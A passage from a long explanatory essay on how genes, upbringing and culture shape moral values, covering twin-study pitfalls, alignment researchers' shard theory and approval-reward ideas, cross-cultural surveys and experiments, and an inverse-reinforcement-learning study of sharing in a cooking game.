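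The formulas can also go wrong if the effects of genes do not add up. Some genes matter only in combination with others, and identical twins have every combination in common while fraternal twins have few. The Swedish twins' scores for persistence are probably a case of this. They correlated at 0.56 for identical twins and 0.11 for fraternal twins, which gives

A = 2(0.56 − 0.11) = 0.90

C = 2 × 0.11 − 0.56 = −0.34

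Identical twins correlate at only 0.56, so the genetic share can't be 90%. In the researchers' model, which did not allow negative shares, the genetic share was 52% and the shared environment's share was zero.

Such genes can also hide a real effect of the home. Say that additive genes account for 30% of the variance in some value, combinations of genes for 20%, and the shared environment for 10%. Fraternal twins share half of the additive part and, in the simplest case, a quarter of the combinations:

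rMZ = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6

rDZ = 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.3

The formulas now give 60% genetic and no shared environment. Both figures are wrong by 10 percentage points, and the error can't be detected from the two correlations. This error might help explain why Willoughby and colleagues found lasting effects of upbringing where many twin studies find none, because an adoption study doesn't have to infer the effect of the home by comparing two kinds of twins.

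These errors partly offset one another, so discarding the twin results would be a mistake. Almost no plausible combination of the errors would reduce the heritability of impartial beneficence or binding concerns to zero. But because of them, a ten-point gap between two estimates should not be treated as meaningful.

### What the non-shared environment contains

In most of these studies, the non-shared environment accounts for about half of the variance or more. If all of this came from each person's own experiences, such as having a teacher the other twin didn't have, experience would be the largest single cause of moral differences.

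But E also contains measurement error. In the Norwegian study, E was 65% for how strongly people react as victims. The two questions about victims correlated at 0.70. A standard formula turns this into the reliability of the two together:

2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.70) ≈ 0.82

So about 18 of the 65 percentage points are disagreement between two questions that should measure the same thing. Some of the remaining 47 will also be noise, because the twins answered the questionnaire only once. If a woman had quarrelled with her neighbour that morning, she might have given angrier answers to both questions, and her twin would not have. Latent factors do not remove this kind of error either, since a bad mood can affect all eight answers.

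Eftedal and colleagues also count chance in development, which involves no learning, as part of E. The share of the variance that comes from experiences unique to one twin could therefore be anywhere from nearly zero to about 47%, and the twin correlations can't narrow that range.

A and C do not cleanly separate experience from everything else either. A includes some effects of experience if genes lead people to seek out particular friends or provoke particular treatment. C leaves out the effects of any event at home that affects two siblings differently. If a divorce makes one twin more forgiving and the other more bitter, those effects are counted under E. Conditions that all the families in a study share, such as the same laws and similar schools, do not show up as variation.

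### Answers to questions are not rewards

The questionnaires differ in how close they come to measuring what people find rewarding. The moral foundations questions about relevance ask people how they think they make moral judgments, which Haidt concedes may differ from how they actually make them. The questions about injustice are more promising, because they ask about anger and guilt. Yet among the Norwegian twins, the correlation between principled sensitivity and how often people said they did things like donating blood or money was only 0.05. The altruism scale used to measure these acts had a reliability of only 0.48, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher, but it is probably still small.

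Answers also depend on factual beliefs, so a twin study of such questions measures the heritability of beliefs and values combined. Results can also depend on the kind of measure. In a meta-analysis of twin studies, Abramson and colleagues found that *emotional empathy*, feeling what others feel, is more heritable than *cognitive empathy*, understanding what they feel. When researchers measured cognitive empathy with a performance test, the shared environment mattered too. Emotional empathy is closer to a reward function than cognitive empathy is. Choices involving real money also give lower heritability estimates than most questionnaires. Cesarini and colleagues (2009) had Swedish twins make choices about giving and attributed about a fifth of the variation to genes.

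Even a gift of real money may not come from an internalised reward for giving. To learn whether twins resemble each other in whether they have this reward, researchers would have to see whether both twins in a pair keep giving, or both stop, when they get nothing in return.

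## If moral values are learned, how can genes make them differ?

Twin studies suggest that genes affect how strongly people feel about fairness or about strangers, but people have to learn their opinions on subjects like factory farming, because no gene could contain them. Some of the most explicit attempts to reconcile these facts come from researchers in *AI alignment*, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Humans are their only example of a learner that ends up with human values, and the researchers disagree about how much of the result comes from genes. They have mostly argued in essays and comment threads, without new experiments.

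### Can genes point at a concept?

In 2022 Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher, proposed *shard theory*. They think the brain starts with crude reward circuitry that scores things like sugar and pain. When a plan leads to a reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that produced the plan. Over time these thoughts become *shards*, learned influences that switch on in particular situations. A toddler who likes sweet drinks develops a shard that favors plans involving juice when juice is nearby. She may also develop one that favors pleasing her grandmother, and what she does depends on which is stronger. In this theory, an adult's values are a large collection of shards, and no gene specifies any of them.

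Turner gives the main reason for this last claim in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI system to value trees. They might write a program that rewards the system for each tree it believes exists. But before training, the system has not learned what a tree is, and nobody knows which parts of its network will represent trees, so the engineers can't specify which parts the program should read. Turner thinks the same problem applies to genes and the fear of death. A child forms the concept of death years after birth, probably in neurons that nobody could have predicted, so genes can't connect those neurons to fear in advance. The same goes for thoughts about one's family or about cheating on a partner. Genes can only use signals that arrive at a known place. For example, they could build a circuit that receives signals from the eye and releases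 a reward at the sight of a cute face.

Turner doubts that concepts end up in predictable places, even relative to each other, because the brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people's brains represent the concept of a person would miss that concept in a blind person, who would then fail to care about others in the usual way. He puts the chance that genes directly access several interesting mental events at about 3%.

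A reviewer of the essay objected that evolution built the brain's older control circuits before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. For example, the thought of a stranger with a knife sets off the body's old fear responses. So an old circuit can become linked to a learned concept without any gene having to specify where that concept is in the brain. Turner answered that he expected some of this to happen, but knew of no evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

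The reviewer's mechanism still relies on learning, so it is compatible with most of shard theory. But it means genes could push many people toward the same abstract value through fairly specific old circuits, and "crude" may be the wrong word for such circuits. If other laboratories confirm that 5-day-old babies prefer helping to hindering, that would also be some evidence against Turner's view.

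### Values as words with feelings attached

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives culture a larger role, arguing that moral values are mainly concepts in language. A child hears people talk about honesty, loyalty and cruelty thousands of times, and her brain learns to predict such talk much as a language model learns to predict text. She can therefore acquire the concepts before she feels much about them. The feelings come from praise and blame, and from hearing adults use words like "honesty" and "cruelty" alongside "good" and "bad".

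Feelings can also spread between ideas that merely occur together. Suppose a woman hates cruelty to animals, and everyone she hears condemning it also condemns import tariffs. She comes to associate the two and begins to dislike tariffs, even though no argument connects them. This could explain why people's opinions on unrelated political issues are so often correlated.

The essay also suggests that culture should matter most when people's basic needs are met. Hunger and pain have powerful effects on learning, but someone with enough to eat gets few strong rewards of this basic kind. She then falls back on asking what she *should* do, and she gets the answer from her culture.

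The author warns that the essay goes well beyond what neuroscience has established and is almost certainly wrong in many respects. The essay plausibly explains why a baby adopted from abroad would grow up with most of the values of her new country. It is less able to explain why two sisters who hear the same conversations at home come to disagree about almost everything. The author accepts that innate drives influence which feelings attach to which concepts, but doesn't say how much.

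### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in October 2022 that shard theory revives the *blank slate*, the view that upbringing and culture account for nearly everything in the mind. He granted that no serious theorist thinks the slate is completely blank, but objected that shard theory seems to give everyone the same few rewards, and so leaves family, schooling and media to explain all the differences between people. Yet twin studies find that many moral, political and religious values are moderately heritable, and that growing up in the same home often makes little difference.

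Miller added that heritability often rises with age. In one study, the heritability of children's prosocial behaviour increased between the ages of 2 and 7, while the effect of their shared home decreased. If genes set up a reward system before birth and experience did the rest, he would expect genes to matter less as experience accumulates. Miller also cites a meta-analysis of 21,057 pairs of siblings in which the heritability of personality fell slightly with age, so the rise doesn't occur for every trait.

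He also thought that Turner's argument would rule out retinas and hearts, which evolution has produced even though genes can't examine the finished organs. But this misses the difficulty Turner raises. A retina develops in the same place in everybody, so genes can connect it to the rest of the brain in advance, whereas the concept of death depends on what a person has learned. Pope replied that shard theory describes how genes can influence values and does not deny that they do. He guessed that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values.

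### Equal lessons, unequal learners

Two brains that learn from scratch can still learn differently. Turner points out that mathematical ability is heritable, although our ancestors were under no pressure to evolve it. He suspects genes affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons connect at first. Steven Byrnes, in a reply to Miller, mentions liking Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani. Genes probably influence such preferences by affecting his sense of taste and his sense of beauty, rather than through a separate gene for each one. Experience can also change them. If he had had his first kiss by the river, he would probably like it a bit more.

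The same can happen with a moral habit. The girl with the sweets learned to expect a reward from sharing because her parents praised her. To let children differ in how much they enjoy praise, we can add a sensitivity s to her learning rule:

w ← w + 0.2(s × r − w)

Here r is 1 when her parents praise her and 0 when they don't. Her sensitivity is 1 and her parents always praise her, so her expectation w eventually settles at 1. Her classmate Noah's parents also always praise him, but he was born with a sensitivity of 0.5, so his expectation settles at 0.5. Her cousin's sensitivity is 1, like hers, but his parents praise him only every other time, so his expectation also hovers around 0.5.

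Noah and the cousin will seem equally willing to share, though Noah differs from the girl because of his genes and the cousin differs from her because of his upbringing. A researcher could tell them apart by changing how often their parents praise them. If the cousin went to live with the girl's family, his expectation would rise toward 1. Noah would stay at 0.5 in the same home, because he already gets as much praise as possible.

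Now imagine a town where half the children have full sensitivity and half have Noah's, and where half of each group have parents who always praise sharing and half have parents who praise it every other time. The children settle at these values:

| | Parents always praise | Parents praise half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full sensitivity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Sensitivity accounts for about 47% of the variance in this town and praise for another 47%. The last 5% comes from the two multiplying instead of adding. If all the parents started praising their children every time, the only scores would be 1 and 0.5, and genes would account for 100% of the variance. Yet every child would still have learned to value sharing from being praised for it, and without praise none would value it.

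Miller's evidence refutes the idea that everyone starts with the same reward function and learns from it in the same way. Miller took shard theory to imply this idea, but Pope said he did not hold it. The evidence does not show that values are unlearned.

Twin studies within one country also can't measure the effect of a culture that everyone there shares, as Byrnes stresses in his essay *Heritability*. Miller's evidence therefore doesn't count against the claim that culture supplies most of our moral concepts. It is better evidence against the view that moral differences *within* a culture come mainly from differences between homes.

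### What Noah might lack

Noah's low sensitivity is made up, but Byrnes has proposed something like it. In *Social drives 2*, he describes an innate *approval reward*, which makes people feel pleasure when their friends and idols feel good about them and displeasure when those people feel bad about them. This would let genes influence morality without specifying any moral concept.

Approval may also determine which desires a person regards as his values. Byrnes imagines wanting both to read in bed and to walk alone outside. If his friends and idols admire people who walk and make fun of people who read, he will think of walking as something he truly cares about and reading as a bad habit he needs willpower to resist. If his friends were studious, he would have the same two desires but think of them the other way round.

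Byrnes thinks people may picture how they look to others as often as 10,000 times a day, because imagining approval also gives a faint reward. If he is right, a child who feels approval more strongly should develop a stronger conscience from the same upbringing. Mira may wince about the broken promise because she imagines what her mother would think, while Tom may imagine his own mother's reaction and hardly mind.

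Byrnes thinks that the people most often called sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal from birth, so they react only weakly to how others feel about them. This fits the finding that fearless toddlers tend to become more callous, though it is not the only explanation. But stronger social feelings don't always make people kinder. Byrnes compares other people's distress to litter in a park. A walker might pick up a single piece, but will avoid a stinking heap by going to another part of the park. Similarly, someone who finds other people's distress unbearable may learn to shut it out. Two people who ignore a crying friend could therefore have opposite innate reward functions.

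One reader objected that a wish for approval explains why people obey norms, but not why anyone first punished others for breaking them. Byrnes answered that people get angry at those who make their lives worse, for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Once onlookers learn that anger shows what a person cares about, a woman whose idol admires honesty can win approval by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible, though it depends on details that Byrnes has not worked out.

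Byrnes bases all this on brain circuits that he admits nobody has yet identified, and he keeps revising the theory. *Heritability* relies partly on his earlier account of how people choose whom to admire, in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, but in June 2026 he added a note to that essay saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

### Drifting toward what suits them

Parents praise and scold their children for eighteen years, yet they seem to have little effect on many adult traits. This is puzzling if children care so much about approval. Byrnes offers two reasons in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. One is that parents control only a small part of what their child finds rewarding. They might praise her a few times a day, sometimes just after she has done something bad that they didn't notice, and she may not even enjoy the praise. But if she enjoys defiance,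 she gets a reward every time she thinks a defiant thought. Byrnes's illustrative guess is that this might happen 3,000 times a day.

The other reason is that people go on learning as adults. Suppose that Leila gets an innate reward of 0.6 from standing up to people in charge. Her parents think this is disrespectful, and their disapproval costs her 0.8, so at home she comes to expect −0.2 from it and keeps quiet. Then she moves to a city where nobody minds. With the same learning rate as before, after standing up to someone n times she will expect

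w = 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8ⁿ

After two occasions her expectation is already above zero, and after five it is 0.34. Her parents taught her a lesson that was true in their house, and she has replaced it with one that suits her better. Byrnes thinks most people gradually change in this way as they switch jobs, fall in love, and try out different friends.

Drift could explain why some traits become more heritable with age. Byrnes imagines a girl whose innate reward function would make authoritarian politics appeal to her. As a sheltered child she never hears the case for it, so she can't become an authoritarian until she is older and meets people who argue for it. The theory also fits rapid changes across whole societies. In the middle of the twentieth century, most American mothers gave up breastfeeding within a single generation, and attitudes to same-sex marriage have changed about as quickly. Neither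 change would have been possible if people always kept the habits and norms they learned as children.

But identical twins don't end up with nearly the same values, as they should if people drifted all the way to what suited them. Measurement error probably explains only part of the difference. Byrnes attributes some of it to luck, such as one twin making a friend who introduces her to a wonderful job and a spouse. He accepts that researchers don't understand these differences well. A commenter on his essay adds that there are so many ways to live that a person could need more than a lifetime to find the most suitable one, so where they start may matter permanently.

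Another reason Leila could change easily is that she had only learned to predict her parents' disapproval. If she had internalised it, defiance would still have felt wrong in the new city. Willoughby and colleagues' findings on egalitarianism in adoptive families suggest that some of what parents teach lasts. Drift is probably real, but the evidence for it is indirect, because nobody has measured children's innate rewards and then followed the children for decades to see whether their values move in the predicted direction.

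### Where childhood leaves a mark

Byrnes himself lists important exceptions. Severe neglect, abuse and poverty, like the conditions in the Bucharest institutions, may change a person for life.

Another exception is what he calls setting defaults. People often take their political party or religion from those around them in childhood, and many never change it. They have little need to, because a big party or church includes people of many temperaments. One Catholic may care most about obedience and another about mercy, and both can find others in the church who agree with them.

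The most important exception for morality may be ideas that a person never encounters. Byrnes's example is Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana that is home to about one American in 100,000. A child who grows up there is far more likely than that to live there as an adult, because she knows the town exists and could easily move back. Everyone has tried being dishonest by adulthood and knows how it feels, but far fewer people have tried giving a tenth of their income to strangers abroad, and some have never heard of anyone doing it. Reinforcement learning calls this the problem of *exploration*, since a learner can't find out how rewarding an action is without trying it. If Leila had never stood up to anyone after leaving home, she would have kept expecting −0.2 from it for the rest of her life.

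Byrnes uses the same idea to explain a survey result. Among readers of a niche online community who had exactly one sibling, 72% were the older of the two. Birth order has little or no effect on personality, and older and younger siblings don't differ systematically in their genes. Byrnes suggests that younger siblings spend their teenage years copying an older sibling's more ordinary interests, and so never discover the community. Others have explained the result differently, and the respondents were self-selected. Still, the result suggests that a family circumstance such as birth order can determine whether someone encounters a set of ideas without much changing their temperament.

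These exceptions cover a lot of morality. A person's religion, party and the ideas she comes across influence what she thinks she owes to God, her country or animals. Byrnes's view that upbringing matters little is therefore more convincing about how strict or sympathetic people are than about what they are strict about or whom they sympathize with. The findings from twin studies on party and church fit this.

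### When genes affect the data

So far, Noah's genes have affected only how he reacts to praise, but genes can also affect how much praise a child gets. Behavioural geneticists call this *gene–environment correlation* and distinguish passive, evocative and active forms.

The passive form arises because parents provide both a child's genes and her home. Sympathetic parents may pass on genes for sympathy and also comfort each other in front of her, without the child doing anything to prompt it. *Heritability* quotes the psychologist Eric Turkheimer on evidence about education. A score calculated from people's DNA accounted for 13% of the variance in how much schooling they had, but only 3% once researchers controlled for their parents' DNA. For height, the equivalent figures were 34% and 28%. Even the DNA that parents had *not* passed on helped to predict their children's schooling, presumably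 because it reflected something about the parents or their circumstances. The home matters unusually much for education, so the passive form may be weaker for moral values.

In the evocative form, other people respond to a child's inherited traits. Byrnes describes a strong-willed child who keeps testing limits, which makes his parents stricter and less affectionate. He also mentions a study in which adoptive parents were harsher toward callous children. The researchers concluded that harsh parenting makes children callous, but Byrnes thinks the parents were obviously reacting to the children. Both could be true, and the research on warm adoptive mothers is some evidence that parents make a difference.

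Noah can show how the evocative form affects the numbers. Suppose that his parents notice how little he reacts to praise, and come to praise him only 80% of the time. His expectation will then settle at around

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Noah is now 0.6 below the girl with the sweets. If his parents praised him as often as hers praise her, 0.1 of that gap would disappear. But an identical twin would tend to get just as little praise, because he would react to it in the same way. A twin study would therefore count the whole gap as genetic.

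In the active form, people choose their experiences. A man who hates conflict may look for gentle friends and learn from them that gentleness is normal. Viewers who pick a news channel that matches their values are another example, if those values are partly inherited. Byrnes's drift is largely this process continued over a lifetime.

Twin studies generally count the active and evocative forms as genetic influence. The passive form usually shows up as shared environment, because both twins grow up in the same home.

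Sometimes a gene affects a trait only through experience. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that aggressive people are more dangerous to someone who is small and weak. A boy with genes for a slight build may therefore learn to fear violence, and perhaps to condemn it, even if his innate reward function is the same as everyone else's. Turkheimer repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that despises children with red hair, underfeeds them and lets other children bully them. Genes for red hair would then be correlated with low IQ scores, and the remedy would be to stop mistreating the children.

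The last 0.1 of Noah's gap depends on both his genes and his data, so it can't be assigned to either one. But we can ask what would happen if his parents praised him more. Byrnes is often pessimistic about such changes. He thinks some people are innately prone to social trauma, and that if they had grown up in another family, something else would have traumatised them. Twin correlations can't test this, because they only describe people in the families they had. Testing it requires an experiment that changes what happens to people regardless of their genes, as the German mentoring lottery did.

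## How much of the moral difference between cultures is learned?

Researchers can't randomly assign people to cultures, so they have to work with existing societies. They can measure how much societies differ, find the age at which their children start to differ, and study people whose society changed while their ancestry stayed the same.

### How far countries differ

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, which contain about 90% of the world's population. The survey measured altruism by asking people how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much of an unexpected €1,000 (adjusted to incomes in each country) they would donate.

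Four-fifths of all pairs of countries differed significantly in altruism. But with about 1,000 people per country, even a gap of 0.11 standard deviations is significant, so a significant difference may still be small. The share of the variance that lies between countries is a better measure of size. It was 12.3% for altruism, and ranged from 7.0% for willingness to take revenge and punish unfairness to 13.5% for patience. The rest lies within each country, as in the invented pair of societies.

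To see how small 12.3% is, pick two people at random. If altruism follows a bell curve, the average gap between them is 2/√π, or about 1.13, times the standard deviation of the population they come from. That gives

same country: 1.13 × √0.877 ≈ 1.06

different countries: 1.13 × 1 = 1.13

Two strangers from different countries are only slightly less alike than two strangers from the same one.

Noise in the answers makes the share of variance between countries look smaller than it is, just as it makes the effect of a mentor look smaller. If 40% of the variance were noise, countries would account for about 20% of the real variance (0.123/0.6).

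It is also unclear which countries are more altruistic. The World Values Survey, another global poll, asks people how much they resemble someone who thinks it important to do something for the good of society. Across 35 countries, Falk and colleagues found that the average answers to this question had a correlation of only 0.20 with their own measure of altruism, and a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. They suspect that the World Values Survey question measures a narrower, more civic kind of altruism.

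Some moral opinions differ far more between countries. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2019 whether society should accept homosexuality, 94% of Swedes said yes, compared with 7% of Nigerians. In a sample with equal numbers of each, nationality would explain about three-quarters of the variance:

(0.94 − 0.07)² / 4 ≈ 0.189

0.189 / (0.505 × 0.495) ≈ 76%

Two countries a full standard deviation apart in altruism would give only

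0.25 / (0.25 + 0.877) ≈ 22%

Sweden and Nigeria are near opposite extremes on a question that divides countries unusually sharply. Still, cultures may differ much more in which acts they condemn than in how much their members would give up for others.

### What sixty societies approve of

Societies that condemn different acts may still praise many of the same ones. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies around the world for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They found 962 such judgments in 3,460 paragraphs, and in 961 of them people regarded the behaviour as good.

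The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in the Pacific, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed that he was not afraid of anyone. Even there, seven other paragraphs described respect for property as good.

This is good evidence against the idea that a society can come to value just anything. But the coding made approval easy to find. The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a positive judgment, even though "loyalty" is a word of praise chosen by the anthropologist. Two of the three coders had also helped develop the theory being tested, which holds that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. On average, they found 4.4 of the seven values in each society. The others may have been absent or simply not recorded.

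Societies that all approve of the same values can also weigh them very differently. Two societies could both praise loyalty to family and village, and still disagree about what a woman should do when her brother steals from the village. Curry and colleagues found nine passages in which helping family conflicted with helping the group. Their list of values leaves out kindness to strangers. They found plenty of praise for sharing, but often couldn't tell whether it meant sharing with relatives, friends or people in general.

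Universality also doesn't show that these values are innate. People everywhere have to raise children and settle disputes, so they could arrive at similar rules by learning from similar problems. Curry and colleagues count both evolved instincts and cultural inventions among the solutions to such problems.

### When children start to follow local adults

If cultures teach people how much to give up for others, children from different societies should start out fairly similar and become less alike as they get older. In 2013, the psychologist Bailey House and colleagues tested this with 326 children between 3 and 14, and 120 adults, from six societies. The participants were city dwellers in Los Angeles, Aka foragers in the Central African Republic, Himba herders in Namibia, Shuar villagers in Ecuador, Martu people in Australia and villagers in Fiji.

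In one game, played in six societies, a child could either take two treats and leave another child with nothing, or take one treat and give the other child one. In every society, children became less willing to share as they approached middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, and older children in each one became more like the local adults. In another game, a child could give the other child a treat without giving up any of their own. Children became more generous in this game as they got older, in much the same way in every society.

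A difference that exists at age 3 could easily come from genes. One that appears at around age 8 and brings children closer to the adults around them is what we would expect if children were learning local rules. Late timing doesn't prove learning, since genes can also act late, as they do in puberty. But a genetic explanation of these results would require populations to differ in genes that start to affect sharing in middle childhood, and only when the child has to give something up. It is simpler to suppose that children notice what adults around them do and approve of.

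Peter Blake and colleagues found a similar pattern for fairness in 2015. They tested 866 pairs of children between 4 and 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets, or reject it so that neither child got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven countries were rejecting divisions that gave them less than their partner. Children in only three countries, Canada, Uganda and the United States, also came to reject divisions that gave them *more*, and they did so at a later age.

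Children almost everywhere seem to develop a dislike of getting less than others, but whether they also come to dislike getting more depends on where they grow up. This fits the experiments in which American adults picked up a stranger's dislike of getting more. The dislike of getting less may still be learned, because children everywhere have siblings and playmates to compare themselves with.

In 2020, House and another group of colleagues added an experiment on how children respond to rules, in eight societies ranging from city dwellers to Hadza foragers in Tanzania. Adults' generosity in each society matched what other members judged to be right. The researchers told some children that sharing was the right choice and others that keeping the rewards was. Children became more responsive to these messages in middle childhood, in much the same way across societies, and their sharing began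 to differ between societies at the same stage.

This is better evidence of learning than age patterns alone, because the researchers decided which message each child heard. The results also suggest how a shared innate disposition could produce different moralities. If children everywhere become keener to follow rules at about the same age, children in cultures with different rules will diverge.

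These experiments compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up. Like the mentoring experiment, they don't show whether children who share more also care more.

### Same ancestors, different society

Adults in different countries differ in ancestry as well as in upbringing. Becker, Enke and Falk, in *Ancient Origins of the Global Variation in Economic Preferences*, report that the longer ago two populations' ancestors separated, the more the populations tend to differ in preferences such as altruism and trust. Genes could produce this pattern, because populations that live apart become genetically different over time. Culture could too, because parents also hand down customs, and populations that separated earlier have had longer to develop different ones.

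Germany offers a way to tell these explanations apart. From the end of the Second World War until 1990, East Germans lived under communism and West Germans did not, though most of their grandparents had been citizens of the same country. In 2007, the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared the two groups' answers to surveys from 1997 and 2002. East Germans were more likely to want the state to support people who were old, ill or out of work, even after the researchers accounted for their economic circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism.

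The gap was also shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would nearly disappear within 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the convergence to older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest to individuals changing their minds. Genes can't explain why the same people changed their minds within a few years.

But Germans were not split between East and West at random. In 2020, Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the regions on either side of the later border already differed in many ways before the war. About a fifth of East Germany's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who left were the ones who most disliked state control, the remaining population would have been more favourable to it even if no one had learned to favour it. This kind of selection can explain part of the original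 gap more easily than the convergence.

Communism also probably didn't change how much people cared about one another. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions determine how well a person does in life. Someone who believes this may support more generous benefits without giving the unemployed any more moral weight. In the 1990s, researchers had students play a game in which they could promise part of any winnings to players who won nothing. Students in eastern Germany promised less than students in western Germany, and they still did about 20 years after reunification. East Germans may well have learned from experience to expect more from the state and less from each other.

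Moving to another country changes a person's society even more abruptly. In 2011, Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal studied immigrants in a survey of 32 countries, mostly European. Immigrants from countries where people strongly favour redistribution tended to favour it themselves. The effect was about as large as that of household income. It was weaker among immigrants who had assimilated more, but still strong among immigrants' children.

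The children could have inherited this preference, so the better evidence of learning is any movement *away* from the views common in the country their parents left. Suppose that support for redistribution averages 70 in the country where Amina's parents grew up and 40 in the country where she did, and that people with her background average 50. Then the share of the gap that has closed is

(70 − 50) / (70 − 40) ≈ 67%

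If the migrants of her parents' generation were typical of the country they left, at least two-thirds of the difference depends on where people live rather than on their ancestry. The rest could come from genes, from what her parents taught her, or both.

However, people who emigrate are often unusual. If these migrants already averaged 60 before they left, the move would have closed only a third of the original gap. Luttmer and Singhal argued that selective migration could not easily explain their results, but they had no survey of the same people before departure. Children adopted from abroad would provide a cleaner test, since their adoptive parents and neighbours usually don't share their ancestry.

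The German and migrant studies mostly concern what people want governments to do, which is only one part of morality. They show that a person's society can change some of her moral opinions within a lifetime, but they don't measure what fraction of the 12.3% in altruism is learned.

### Different rewards in a cooking game

Even when a cultural difference is learned, it could be a difference in rewards, in beliefs or in how people make decisions. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to estimate the rewards using inverse reinforcement learning. They want AI systems to learn a community's values by observing its members, as a child might. They tested the method on 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to be more generous, because earlier researchers had described Latino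 culture as less individualistic.

Each player ran one half of a kitchen and had 60 seconds to cook as many onion soups as possible. The player's onions were close to the stove, while the cook in the other half had to walk much further for onions. The player could spare the other cook the trip by leaving an onion on a counter between them, but this took time away from making soup. The players didn't know that the other cook was a computer program. It asked for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

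In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. This is a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, so by the formula from the mentoring study, group membership explains about

0.367 × 0.633 × 0.40² ≈ 4%

of the variance in sharing. In an earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), the researchers report that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8%. As in the global survey, most of the variation was within the groups.

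The players then spent a round on the harder side of the kitchen, where half of them, chosen at random, had a partner who shared onions. When they returned to the easier side, those who had received help shared about twice as much as they had at first, while the others hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White players was no longer significant. One minute of experience affected this kind of generosity substantially, though people may just have been returning a favour.

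To infer a reward function, the researchers described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, recording details like where the player stood and whether the other cook had an onion. A neural network turned these numbers into a reward. A simulated player then learned to collect as much of this reward as possible, and the researchers compared the situations it reached with those the human players had reached. They adjusted the network to reduce the difference and repeated the process many times, separately for each group.

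If having onions oneself is worth 1, the estimated value of the other cook having them was 0.27 for the Latino players and 0.08 for the White players. These numbers may not be moral weights like Ann's and Bea's, because the method assumes that everyone pursues rewards in the same way, so any difference in behaviour shows up as a difference in reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot confirm such an assumption. Perhaps more of the Latino players noticed the requests for help, or thought that the experiment was about teamwork.

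The groups also differed in gender, with men making up 48% of the Latino players and 22% of the White players, and men shared more than women. When Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, age and politics, Latino players still shared significantly more. But they trained each group's reward function on all its players without controlling for these factors, so part of the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may reflect gender.

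The method doesn't show where a reward came from. The Latino players would get the same 0.27 whether they had learned to share from their families, inherited a warmer temperament or read the instructions differently. The players also had little to lose, because the researchers paid them the same amount however many soups they made.

Oliveira and colleagues then put the inferred rewards into a simulated game about giving away money, and the program trained on Latino players donated more often than the one trained on White players. No people played that game, so we don't know whether the prediction is right. As a reason for caution, the researchers mention that Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. If a description can change how the same men play, rewards inferred from choices about onions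 may not carry over to money.

### Shared values and a reluctance to act

Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023) make nearly the opposite assumption in *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*. They propose that people everywhere value things in much the same way, and that cultures differ in a bias that affects how people decide.

The researchers began with ratings from an earlier study, in which American students judged how much they valued various people, such as a nun, a soldier or a thief, compared with a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. Students in Britain and China then faced dilemmas in which one person was about to die and could be saved only by causing someone else's death. In two of the three experiments, either side could be a group of up to 53 people.

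Cohen, Quinlan and Liu model each decision as a *random walk*. While someone thinks about a dilemma, evidence pushes her toward one option or the other in small, noisy steps, and she decides when she reaches the boundary for either option. The American ratings determine which way the steps tend to go and how reliably. A person with no bias starts halfway between the boundaries, while someone reluctant to intervene starts closer to the boundary for doing nothing, so she needs more evidence to act.

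A simplified version shows how the model separates values from bias. Suppose that Lin has to choose between a nun and a thief, that the boundaries are ten steps apart, and that each step has a 55% chance of favouring the nun because Lin values her more. If Lin starts in the middle, she will save the nun 73% of the time. Now suppose that she starts three steps closer to doing nothing. Her chance of saving the nun becomes

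thief about to die, so doing nothing saves the nun: 92%

nun about to die, so saving her requires action: 38%

If Lin had no bias but valued the thief more, so that each step had a 55% chance of favouring him, she would save the nun only 27% of the time in *both* cases. A difference in values changes whom people save, regardless of who is in danger, while a bias changes how often they act, regardless of who benefits. Response times also help distinguish the two, because a biased person takes longer to reach the option she starts further from.

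In the model, the 39 Chinese students in the final analysis started 57% of the way from the middle to the boundary for doing nothing. The shift was 10% and about 4% in the two British experiments. The American ratings explained 93% of the variation in the Chinese students' average choices and response times when the model included this starting bias toward doing nothing, and 32% when it didn't. Adding the bias should not have improved the predictions so much if the Chinese students had ranked the people in the dilemmas very differently from the American students.

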